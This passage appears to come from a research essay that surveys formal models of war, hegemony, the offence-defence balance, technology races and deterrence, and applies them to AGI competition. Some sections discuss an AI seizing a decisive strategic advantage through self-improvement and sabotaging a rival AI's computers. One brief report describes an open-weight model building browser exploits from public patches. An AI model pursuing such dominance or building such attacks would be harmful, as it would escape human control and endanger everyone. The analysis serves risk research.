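Peace is possible if γ is below 1, even though the poorer ruler in any unequal pair would gain on average from a single war. The prospect of further wars must be what deters it. Suppose three neighbours hold 35, 35 and 30 units and γ is 0.5. If the poorest could fight one war and stop, it would expect to end up with about 31 units. But if it won, it would hold 65 units, and its remaining neighbour, with 35, would then want to attack it. The poorest ruler would therefore have to win twice to keep its gains, which lowers its expected holdings to about 28 units. So it doesn't attack, and for similar reasons neither do the others.

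This peace requires rough equality. With holdings of 50, 30 and 20, the poorest ruler would rather fight than accept a lasting peace, because it expects 23.4 units from fighting, more than the 20 it holds, even if it has to fight both rivals. Dziubiński and colleagues also derive a bound beyond which peace is impossible for any set of kingdoms. With three kingdoms and γ = 0.5, hegemony is certain if one of them has at least 16 times as much as the other two combined, because the large kingdom's holdings are then always worth fighting for.

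A γ below 1 does not prevent hegemony if conquest is gradual. In a 2019 revision of the paper, Dziubiński and colleagues let winners take pieces of a kingdom instead of the whole. A ruler that has expanded can then lose a war without losing everything. This makes further wars safer for it, and hegemony results whether γ is above or below 1.

#### The cost of war

All these wars have been free. If each one destroys a fraction δ of the combined resources, the richer side in the 60 and 40 example, with γ = 2, expects 69.2 × (1 − δ). That falls below 60 once δ exceeds about 13 per cent, and the poorer side never wanted to fight. The same method gives the destruction needed to deter war for other divisions of the 100 units:

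| Division | γ = 2 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 2% | 1% |
| 60 and 40 | 13% | 11% |
| 70 and 30 | 17% | 24% |
| 90 and 10 | 9% | 60% |

Dziubiński and colleagues report the same pattern for two rulers. When γ is above 1, war is least attractive between near equals, because the stronger side has little advantage, and between very unequal rulers, because the weaker one has little worth taking. When γ is below 1, only near equality discourages war, because a poor ruler will accept enormous destruction for a chance at a rich one's kingdom.

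With more than two rulers, small costs don't change the earlier results, and very large costs stop all wars. At intermediate costs, geography matters. A poor state that lies between two richer ones can keep the peace between them, because neither gains enough from crossing it. Nuclear weapons may both lower γ and raise δ, and each change would favour peace.

### Who starts the wars

In *Conflict Initiation Function Shapes the Evolution of Persistent Outcomes in Group Conflict*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024) think economists have paid too much attention to who wins wars and too little to who begins them. In their model, groups hold units of a fixed stock of resources. Wars are rare and may come from miscalculation or loss of control as much as from strategy. The likelihood of war between two groups depends on their relative strength. Any group that starts a war, however weak,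 has some chance of gaining at least one unit.

They then ask which distributions of power the system would occupy almost all the time if wars became extremely rare. If strong groups are more likely to attack weak ones than the reverse, the system settles into hegemony. If weak groups are more likely to attack strong ones, it settles into an equal division, which they call a balance of power. If strength makes no difference to who attacks, every distribution can persist. The contest function can affect how long the system takes to settle, but not which distributions it settles into.

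Suppose that when two groups meet, the stronger attacks with probability 1 in 100 and the weaker with probability 1 in 10,000. A hegemon has nobody left to rob, so only a revolt by groups with nothing can end its rule. Revolts are the rarest kind of war, and every other distribution can be ended by a more common kind. The system therefore enters hegemony fairly quickly and leaves it very slowly, and this difference grows as both kinds of war become rarer. If weaker groups are instead the more likely attackers, an equal division lasts longest because no group in it is weak.

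Bilancini and colleagues suggest that weak groups may attack because they have little to lose, feel envy, or follow a code of honour that obliges them to answer an insult. Strong groups may attack because they are likely to win, can absorb a defeat, or believe their superiority entitles them to expand. Bilancini and colleagues concede that a contest function favouring the strong could itself make the strong more aggressive, which makes their results closer to those of Dziubiński and colleagues than they first appear. In a single war between two resource-maximising rulers, the richer one wants to attack when γ is above 1, and the poorer one when γ is below 1.

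### Outsiders

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, offer another reason why hegemony might not last. In their model, societies gain and lose land one unit at a time. While at least two societies hold land, each loses a unit with a fixed probability in each period. A hegemon loses land less often, and how much less depends on its total state power minus the strength of outsiders. Outsiders are powers behind a barrier, such as a sea or a desert, that can interfere in the region but are hard to conquer. They cite Britain's habit of supporting the weaker side in continental wars.

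Suppose two equally powerful societies compete for 100 units of land. If outsiders are so strong that a hegemon loses land as often as anyone else, one society or the other will hold everything only about 2 per cent of the time. That figure rises to about 17 per cent if the hegemon loses land a tenth as often, about 67 per cent if a hundredth as often, and 95 per cent if a thousandth as often. So outsiders can keep a hegemony from lasting without defeating the hegemon outright, as long as they regularly help someone regain a foothold, after which the ordinary struggle resumes.

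A state must also be able to combine the power of all its territory. Large states are hard to break if twice the land can support twice the army in one place, but not if an army that size would starve. Levine and Modica use this to explain why nomadic foragers, who could not store food, did not build hegemonies.

In their model, nothing selects for a benevolent hegemon. They distinguish the institutions that give people the highest welfare from those that produce the most state power. The second kind place fewer restraints on officials, who can therefore collect more tax. When outsiders are weak, the society with more state power rules nearly all the time, and it is typically the worse one to live in. Hegemonies occasionally fall, and the model predicts that bands of fanatics will often bring them down, because fanatics will fight for a while without the usual rewards.

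### Why the models disagree

| Model | Why wars happen | What a loser forfeits | When several powers survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer | Each side weighs fighting against producing | Part of the contested resources | Low decisiveness and sufficient incomes |
| Dziubiński and colleagues | A ruler expects to gain, or fears a larger enemy later | Everything, permanently | γ below 1 with similar resources, or destructive wars |
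| Bilancini and colleagues | Rare events that depend on relative strength | Any amount, which it may regain | Weak groups attack more readily than strong ones |
| Levine and Modica | A constant background of conflict | One unit of land at a time | Strong, protected outsiders |

The largest difference is whether defeat is permanent. In the model of Dziubiński and colleagues, the loser is eliminated, so hegemony is permanent. In the model of Bilancini and colleagues, a group with nothing can still revolt and win something back. They therefore have to exclude the exact ratio formula, which gives such a group no chance of winning. Their balance of power depends on that chance. If a hegemon could make revolt impossible, its rule would be permanent, and as long as each period carried some small chance of hegemony, a hegemon would eventually emerge. The tendency of the weak to attack the strong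 could only delay this.

Bilancini and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for the past, since conquered peoples have often recovered their independence. The future could be different if Hoffman and Bostrom are right that a singleton might suppress its rivals permanently.

A similar difficulty applies to Levine and Modica's outsiders, who can restrain a region's ruler because they are safe from it. A ruler of the whole world would have no outsiders, unless some group lived beyond its reach.

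The models also differ in how much their actors think ahead. The universal war above γ = 1 requires rulers to work out that somebody will attack and that waiting will leave them worse off. Bilancini and colleagues' groups don't calculate at all. Real governments are somewhere in between, but they can also form alliances against the strongest, pay each other off and sign treaties, which none of these models allow. The bargaining described earlier would let two rulers avoid many of the wars that Dziubiński and colleagues predict, at least when they could trust each other to keep the bargain. Their theorem is best read as describing what happens when rulers can't do any of these things.

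### What bounded aims would change

Dziubiński and colleagues give their rulers linear utility, but point out that diminishing utility would act like a cost of war. In the 60 and 40 example, a richer side with square-root utility would need a 77 per cent chance of victory before it attacked for gain. That requires a γ of about 3, whereas a ruler with linear utility needs only a little more than 1. A ruler who got no extra utility beyond 30 units wouldn't attack for gain at any γ.

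Suppose the three rulers in the earlier example, with 50, 30 and 20 units and γ = 2, are all satiated at 30. The first two already have all they want. The third has only two thirds of what it wants, but to get more it would have to risk everything for a 31 per cent chance of beating even the weaker of the other two. All three prefer peace, and if they know this about each other, they can avoid the universal war even though the technology of war is unchanged.

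If only the strongest ruler has linear utility, it attacks because it expects to end up with 72.8 units. The satiated ruler with 30 units attacks too, because it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving if it attacks first and a 16 per cent chance if it waits for the other two to fight. The weakest also attacks. One greedy ruler is therefore enough to start a war if it is strong. Which ruler's aims have to be bounded depends on decisiveness, γ. At γ = 2, a greedy weak ruler would not attack, because it would expect to lose by doing so. At γ = 0.5, the weak ruler is the dangerous one, since war raises its expected holdings from 20 to 23.4 units.

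In the model of Bilancini and colleagues, the condition for a balance of power is that rich groups are less aggressive than poor ones. Bounded aims would help if they had this effect, but they could also make a rich group less worried about losing a war, because it could lose some of its surplus and still meet those aims.

In Levine and Modica's model, officials do not want their neighbours' land. They build state power to collect taxes, which they would rather spend on jewellery than on swords, but the swords are useful when a conflict comes. When outsiders are weak, the society that arms most heavily still ends up ruling nearly all the time, so its officials' lack of interest in conquest does not make its neighbours safer.

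## How technology shifts the balance between rivals

In the conflict models, decisiveness and the cost of war are constants, but inventions change both. Inventions also change things most of those models leave out, such as whether attacking is easier than defending, how far an army can travel, how large an organisation can grow before it works badly, and how fast rivals' economies grow relative to each other.

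### Attack and defence

The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. It describes how much a side gains from being the attacker, whereas decisiveness describes how much it gains from having more arms. Jervis and many later scholars have argued that the world is more dangerous when attack is easy, because greedy states expect to gain more from conquest and frightened states have more reason to strike first.

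Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, think this is right only up to a point. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. War eliminates the loser for good. If the attacker has *a* units of arms and the defender has *d*, the attacker wins with probability

*p* = *ma* / (*ma* + *d*)

where *m* is the offensive advantage. If *m* is 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms to have an even chance. If *m* is one third, the attacker needs three times the defender's.

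When *m* is low, each state needs few arms to deter the other. As *m* rises, each needs more. Suppose, for example, that each state earns 1 unit a year, gets another 0.1 from its share of whatever the two dispute, and values each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's. A lasting peace without arms is then worth 11 units to each state. Suppose also that victory would be worth 12 units after the costs of war, and that an attacker would first have to spend a full year's earnings on arms.

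| Offensive advantage (*m*) | Attacker's chance against equal arms | Share of earnings each state must spend on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.33 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 20% |
| 0.61 or more | 38% or more | No amount is enough |

Peace breaks down abruptly here, while defenders still have the advantage. Raising *m* from 0.1 to 0.5 costs each state another 9 per cent of its earnings, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.61 ends the peace. Someone watching military technology improve gradually could easily miss that threshold.

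Once war is unavoidable and attackers have the edge, a further shift towards attack makes things somewhat better, partly because extra arms matter less and so states spend less on them. Ten per cent more arms raises an attacker's chance of success from 50 to 52.4 per cent if *m* is 1, but only from 90.9 to 91.7 per cent if *m* is 10. Wars are also shorter. In one version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1). The average war takes eleven operations if *m* is 0.1, two if *m* is 1 and just over one if *m* is 10.

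Bressler and colleagues conclude that welfare is U-shaped in offensive advantage. States do best when defence is strong, worst in the middle, and somewhat better again when attack is very easy. One of their examples is Japan, where for over a century warlords fought from networks of castles and nobody could conquer the country. In the late sixteenth century, rulers with large permanent armies and siege cannon learned to take castles quickly. By 1600 one ruler controlled Japan, and a long peace followed. (Before that peace, the unified army had nobody left to fight at home and invaded Korea, in a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.)

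The right-hand side of the U is not very reassuring, though. In the worked case, a state with an even chance of winning 12 units expects 6, or almost 7 if it hardly has to arm. Peace is worth 9 even if it costs 20 per cent of earnings. Bressler and colleagues show that a sudden shift towards attack can leave states better off than an expensive peace, but only if war is cheap and the winner gets a lot out of what it conquers. They add that governments have often expected quick victories and got years of attrition instead, as Germany did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did after invading Iran in 1980.

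More importantly for limited competition, the U-shape describes how well off states are on average, before anyone knows who will win, and not how many survive. In this model, only one state is left soon after deterrence fails, however good life in that state is.

The one exception is that nobody attacks, no matter how easy attacking is, if even a certain victory would do the attacker more harm than good. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition, and nuclear weapons can satisfy it if each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack. If a first strike could destroy the other side's weapons, the same weapons would give the attacker an extreme advantage. So whether nuclear weapons keep the peace depends partly on other technology, such as the means of hiding and finding missiles.

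Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, citing the lack of any long-run trend in death rates from conflict. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. This seems correct, because deaths could be low either when nobody dares to attack or when attackers win so quickly that few people die.

### When both sides spend more

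New technology often gives each side more of what it already has, such as more drones or more hours of skilled work. If only the ratio of forces mattered, as in the contest function, doubling both sides would change nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why it might change a great deal. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the economist Michelle Garfinkel, who wrote with Skaperdas.)

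The first model is of an invasion. A defender has to guard ten points along a front without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker can concentrate its forces, but at most one unit fits at any point, and breaking through takes twice as many troops as the defender has there. The table shows what happens when both sides have equal forces.

| Units on each side | Units that break through |
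|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

If each side has one unit of force, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at each point, so the attacker can break through at one of them. When both sides have five units, the defender has half a unit at each point, which is enough to stop the largest force that can fit there.

The second model shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker can use about 9 of its 10. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero.

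Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. Extra effort first helps the attacker exploit gaps, then later helps the defender close them. They doubt that missile defence works this way but think defence against drone swarms might.

AI that searches for software flaws increases both attackers' and defenders' effort at once. The model therefore suggests a dangerous period followed by a safer one, provided that defenders make the effort and eventually find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that attackers who invest will have the advantage over companies that don't. Defenders' discoveries also help attackers until the fixes reach users' computers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which a freely downloadable AI model built working attacks on a popular web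 browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### The reach of force

Armies generally get weaker as they move away from home. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), called the rate at which this happens the *loss-of-strength gradient*. Suppose one power has a strength of 100 at home, and another, 1,000 kilometres away, has a strength of 70. If the stronger power's army loses 4 units of strength every 100 kilometres, it arrives with 60 and can't win. If railways reduce the loss to 2 units, it arrives with 80 and can win.

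Even with the same railways, the weaker power would arrive with only 50 units of strength and face 100. It is safe as long as the strength its rival loses on the way, which is the gradient multiplied by the distance, is greater than the difference in their home strength. Better transport reduces this loss, so it tends to reduce the number of powers that can survive independently, unless they are nearly equal in strength.

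Napoleon's campaigns, which Bressler and colleagues discuss, show how much the gradient can depend on supplies. In central Europe his troops could live off rich farmland and move fast. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months, and the next year he took Berlin 19 days after invading Prussia. Russia was poorer and much larger, so his army had to bring its food. He assembled 685,000 men for the invasion of 1812 and lost most of them.

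Cyberattacks lose almost no force over distance. If they became a main way of fighting, seas and deserts would protect outsiders less than they did in Levine and Modica's account of hegemony. Settling space might restore some of that protection, since an attacking fleet could take decades to arrive, giving the defenders that long to prepare.

### The size of organisations

A conqueror also has to run what it conquers, and large human organisations tend to be inefficient. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that draws on Bostrom, explains why. Members pursue their own interests, which is harder to notice in a large group, and information has to pass through more layers of management.

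These losses affect who survives. Suppose doubling an organisation's size makes it only 1.8 times as effective. Effective strength then grows as size to the power 0.85, and in the contest function that exponent multiplies γ. A γ of 1.1 would behave like a γ of 0.93, which is below the threshold at which the richer of two rivals starts to gain from war. If someone then found a way to run large organisations without these losses, the effective γ would return to 1.1, and big powers would have a new reason to attack small ones even with no change in weapons.

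AI might have this effect if copies of a program cooperate as well as Hoffman expects. They could also exchange information much faster than people and would be less likely to leak secrets to rivals.

Wu doubts that efficiency and secrecy would be enough for one AI to dominate. Rivals may also be working in secret, and they don't need to steal the leader's methods if they can develop their own. Resisting domination is also usually easier than imposing it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not come to rule the world.

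### Unequal growth

If two economies start out equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the first takes about 71 years to become twice as large. If they grow by 30 and 20 per cent, it takes less than nine years. Faster growth for both rivals can therefore produce the large, rapid shifts of power that, in Powell's account, make promises unreliable and preventive war tempting.

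Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If the growth rate keeps rising as an economy develops, the leader pulls away from a follower on the same path, because the leader is always at a later stage and so grows faster. As an extreme example, suppose that a country's output is inversely proportional to the time left before some future date, and that a follower traces the same path a year later. Ten years before that date, the leader's economy is 10 per cent larger. One year before, it is twice as large, and four days before, it is about 90 times as large. No real economy could follow this path to the end, so the leader's final margin would depend on when growth ran into physical limits.

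In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. Davidson concludes that the leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard. It could in principle do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

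Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one country from outgrowing them. That is a large omission when asking who would end up in charge, because countries that expected to shrink to less than 1 per cent of the world economy would have strong reason to act while they still could. But the argument does show that limited competition could end without conquest, if one country grew too large for its rivals to resist.

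Rivals already start from unequal positions. According to *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). New capacity is doubling every nine months.

### What it would take to pull away

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology or other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the world. An agent could gain one slowly by outgrowing everyone else, or perhaps faster by being the first to build an AI that improves itself or designs better successors.

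The advantage from a head start depends on how long it is compared with the time the AI's capability takes to double. Suppose the leading AI starts improving itself six months before its closest rival, which then improves in the same way. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable when the rival starts. If it doubles every year, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable. If capabilities simply add up, two such rivals working together could outmatch a leader with a 1.4-fold lead, but it would take 64 to match one with a 64-fold lead.

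The leader's advantage also depends on the returns to self-improvement. Those figures assume that each doubling takes as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, the leader is about ten times as capable as its rival when the rival starts. The ratio falls to 2.6 six months later and to 1.6 a year after that. The leader would then have perhaps a few months to turn its advantage into lasting control. If each doubling came faster than the last, the gap would widen instead.

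Doubling times of a month may not last long, because training a large model can take months, and chips, data centres and power stations take longer to build. But an AI might find ways to improve without retraining from scratch.

Even a huge lead in capability has to be converted into power over rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this step as a race. The first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second prepares a defence. The first wins if

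attack time < lag + defence time

If the lag is six months and a defence takes one month, the leader has seven months to act. That might be long enough to sabotage a rival's computers, but it is probably too short to win elections or buy up the competition. If the lag is only two weeks, the leader has about six weeks. In one illustration, someone who is confident that the lag will be months, and that attacks and defences will take only days, arrives at a probability of at least 92 per cent that there will be a single winner.

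The model makes that result more likely by assuming that there are only two AIs, that they can't bargain, and that an attack always works if it comes before the defence is ready. In the simplest version, the time each AI takes to become powerful makes no difference because it is the same for both. Doubling time still matters indirectly, since a leader that improves quickly could shorten the time its attack takes.

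### How large the leads are now

The most regular measurements compare closed AI models, which companies keep on their own servers, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grew because no better open-weight model came out in the following month.

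Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

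Part of a gap may also be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's developer reduced its ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it. A developer that does this can keep the full ability in a private version.

The gap between the leading developer and its nearest rival matters more for whether a single winner emerges, but these figures don't measure it. That gap seems to be smaller. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google was closer to the top than it had been since February.

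But all of this concerns publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A company that was starting to pull ahead would have good reason to keep its best system private, so public models could look evenly matched even while one company was gaining a decisive lead.

A lag in days is also a poor measure of relative power unless we know how fast capability doubles. With a 93-day lag, the leader is about eight times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.2 times as capable if it doubles every year. Test scores also don't measure how long an attack or a defence would take, or who has the chips, factories and armies. The close scores at the top are decent evidence that no developer had an overwhelming public lead in late 2026, but much weaker evidence that none will get one.

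### Which changes favour which outcome

Technological change can help limited competition last or help end it. Such competition is most likely to last where defence takes few resources, force weakens quickly over distance, large organisations are clumsy, and inventions spread faster than the leader can exploit them. It can also last where war would ruin even the winner, though weapons that destructive could cause extinction if deterrence fails.

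Competition is most likely to become total when deterrence still prevents conquest but leaves each side little to spend on anything else. A single agency is most likely to rule when attack is easy and victory takes few resources, when distance and size are no obstacle, or when the leader's capability doubles many times before anyone catches up.

The same invention can belong in more than one of these groups. Tools for finding software flaws may help attackers at first and defenders a few years later. A missile may deter an attack or encourage one, depending on whether the other side can find it before it is launched. The order in which inventions arrive also matters, because even a perfect defence can't help a rival that has already lost everything.

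## How competition could end in extinction

Small yearly risks of extinction add up, like the risks of collapse discussed earlier. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but falls each year to 98 per cent of the previous year's level, the chance of surviving the century is 65 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is still about 61 per cent.

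When yearly risks are small, the chance of surviving all of them is roughly e<sup>−R</sup>, where *R* is their sum. In the falling case, the sum is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the chance of survival is roughly 61 per cent. If the sum grows without limit, extinction is certain, even if the risk falls every year. For example, the risk could be 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on. It would drop below 0.1 per cent within a thousand years, but the chance of surviving that long would be 9 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten thousand years would be 1 per cent.

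### The vulnerable world hypothesis

New inventions could stop the risk from shrinking. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided black balls through luck rather than care.

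The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three parts:

- States cannot police their territory well enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
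- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Anarchy between states is only the second part, so a world government that policed its citizens badly would still be vulnerable to some black balls. There are four types of black ball.

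| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want destruction |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whichever power attacks first survives nearly unharmed | Great powers with ordinary motives, such as fear |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage for a small gain |
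| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into a different form of matter | Researchers who believe the experiment is safe |

Only the safe first strike comes directly from rivalry between great powers. Easy nukes would be dangerous even if every government were friendly. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and a few hundred could destroy most large cities. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number could lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude, persuading half of these people to change their minds would lower the risk by only about 6 percentage points.

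In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon expects AGI to make biological and chemical weapons easier for terrorists and other small groups to obtain. He considers this danger more serious than a great-power war in a world with AGI. Every state would have to stop its own residents from obtaining them. If 195 states each had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 14 per cent. Rivalry adds to the danger indirectly, because states that distrust each other are reluctant to allow inspections.

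Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened to kill everyone. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, and says that civilisation wouldn't necessarily be doomed if it were, because someone could develop a defence that removes the vulnerability. Even if we knew there was a black ball in the urn, we could infer little about the probability of disaster without also knowing what humanity will draw before it.

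### Racing towards a danger that everyone fears

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study would have resolved the uncertainty. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait but feared that Germany would not. If they had gone ahead and accidentally ignited the atmosphere, rivalry would have been the reason they took the risk.

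*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this situation. Two or more players each choose how powerful to make their version of a new technology, and more power means fewer safety restrictions. If any version exceeds an unknown threshold of power, it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends only on the highest power any player chooses. If no catastrophe occurs, the players compete for a prize, and their chances of winning follow the contest function described earlier, with power in place of arms and decisiveness γ as the exponent.

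A catastrophe gives every player a payoff of −1, losing the contest gives 0 and winning gives π. If *F* is the probability of catastrophe and *p* is a player's chance of winning if there is none, the player's expected payoff is

(1 − *F*)*p*π − *F*

The value of π measures how much risk a player would accept to win. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept at most about one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points.

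Suppose two such players have γ at 3, face a risk that rises in proportion to power, and begin with technology that carries a 1 per cent risk. If one makes its technology 10 per cent more powerful, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 57 per cent. It would accept about 0.7 percentage points of extra risk for that gain, but the extra power adds only 0.1. Its rival then has every reason to catch up, because staying behind would lower its chance of winning without making it any safer. Once they are level again, at a higher risk, each has the same incentive to move ahead. This continues until the risk reaches about 6.7 per cent, where the risk added by a further 10 per cent of power slightly outweighs the better chance of winning.

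In equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, all players take the same risk, even if some are more cautious than others. The player who values victory most determines how low that risk can be. This table gives the lowest risk that can hold in equilibrium when every player has a π of 0.1. (Polborn's own formula gives lower figures for ten players at high γ, because it checks only whether a player would gain from a small increase in power. With many rivals, a large jump can pay when a small one doesn't.)

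| Decisiveness (γ) | Two players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 14% |
| 30 | 42% | 34% |

Every player in this table values victory less than a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. They still act recklessly because each weighs only the extra risk from its next step against the extra chance of winning. When γ is 30, a 10 per cent advantage in power gives odds of about 17 to 1, so even a tiny lead is worth considerable risk to a player. Yet the players end up with the same odds against each other as if all had been careful. A single developer would have no reason to take this risk.

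These are also the best equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because a player gains nothing by being careful once its rival has dropped them.

Polborn finds that adding a third or fourth competitor makes the competition safer, because each player is then less likely to win by pushing a little harder. This holds if the newcomers are no more reckless than the original players, which seems optimistic. If one of ten players has a π of 0.5, and so would accept five points of risk for ten points of winning probability, the lowest equilibrium risk at γ = 3 is about 13 per cent, twice the risk with two careful players.

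The model describes a single race between players who cannot make a binding agreement. If they could verify each other's restrictions, they would all gain from a common limit. Without such a limit, even moderate risks become serious when races recur. Ten races with a 6.7 per cent risk each would leave about an even chance of surviving them all.

It is less clear whether a faster race is more dangerous. In the collection on AGI and security, Brundage argues that it is, because competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Both could be right about the effect they describe. For example, a yearly risk of 2 per cent gives a total risk of 18 per cent over ten years. Compressing the race into three years reduces the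 total to 14 per cent if the yearly risk rises to 5 per cent, but increases it to 27 per cent if the yearly risk rises to 10 per cent.

### How deterrence limits war

Nuclear deterrence shows that more destructive technology need not lead to destruction. In Polborn's model, additional power improves a player's chance of winning. But once two states can each destroy the other's cities, additional warheads may do very little for either, and any victory would leave the winner devastated too.

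This depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. According to Bostrom, strategists widely believe that both superpowers had one by the mid-1960s, in large part because of submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Before then, American war plans leaned more towards striking first in a crisis. The alternatives to submarines had disadvantages. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock was expensive and made accidents more likely. Large numbers of missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but they could also threaten the other side's missiles and so make that side more nervous.

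Submarines are useful because an attacker is unlikely to sink all of them. Suppose a state has ten at sea, any one of which could devastate the attacker. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, its chance of sinking all ten is only 35 per cent. It would need a 99 per cent chance against each submarine to have a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. But these figures assume that the ten searches succeed or fail independently. A new sensor that made the oceans transparent would expose every submarine at once, which is close to what Bostrom imagines in the safe first strike.

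Fearon doubts that AGI could make a first strike safe for the attacker. A state that feared such a strike could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys or smuggle nuclear bombs into the enemy's cities. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. This is a good argument that an attacker could not count on escaping retaliation, but Fearon acknowledges that attempts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. Hiding nuclear bombs in cities, for example, might lead to fewer deliberate wars but more accidents.

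Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that if a government thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it with a first strike, it may attack to prevent this, even if no such capability is possible. Deterrence also works only on people who care about the consequences, so it offers little protection against the apocalyptic residual.

Deterrence makes war less likely by making it more destructive. Even if it cut the chance of a great-power war from 2 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent, there would still be an 18 per cent chance of at least one such war in a century, and that war could be fought with the weapons kept for deterrence. The world's arsenals held about 70,000 nuclear warheads at their peak in 1986.

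### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

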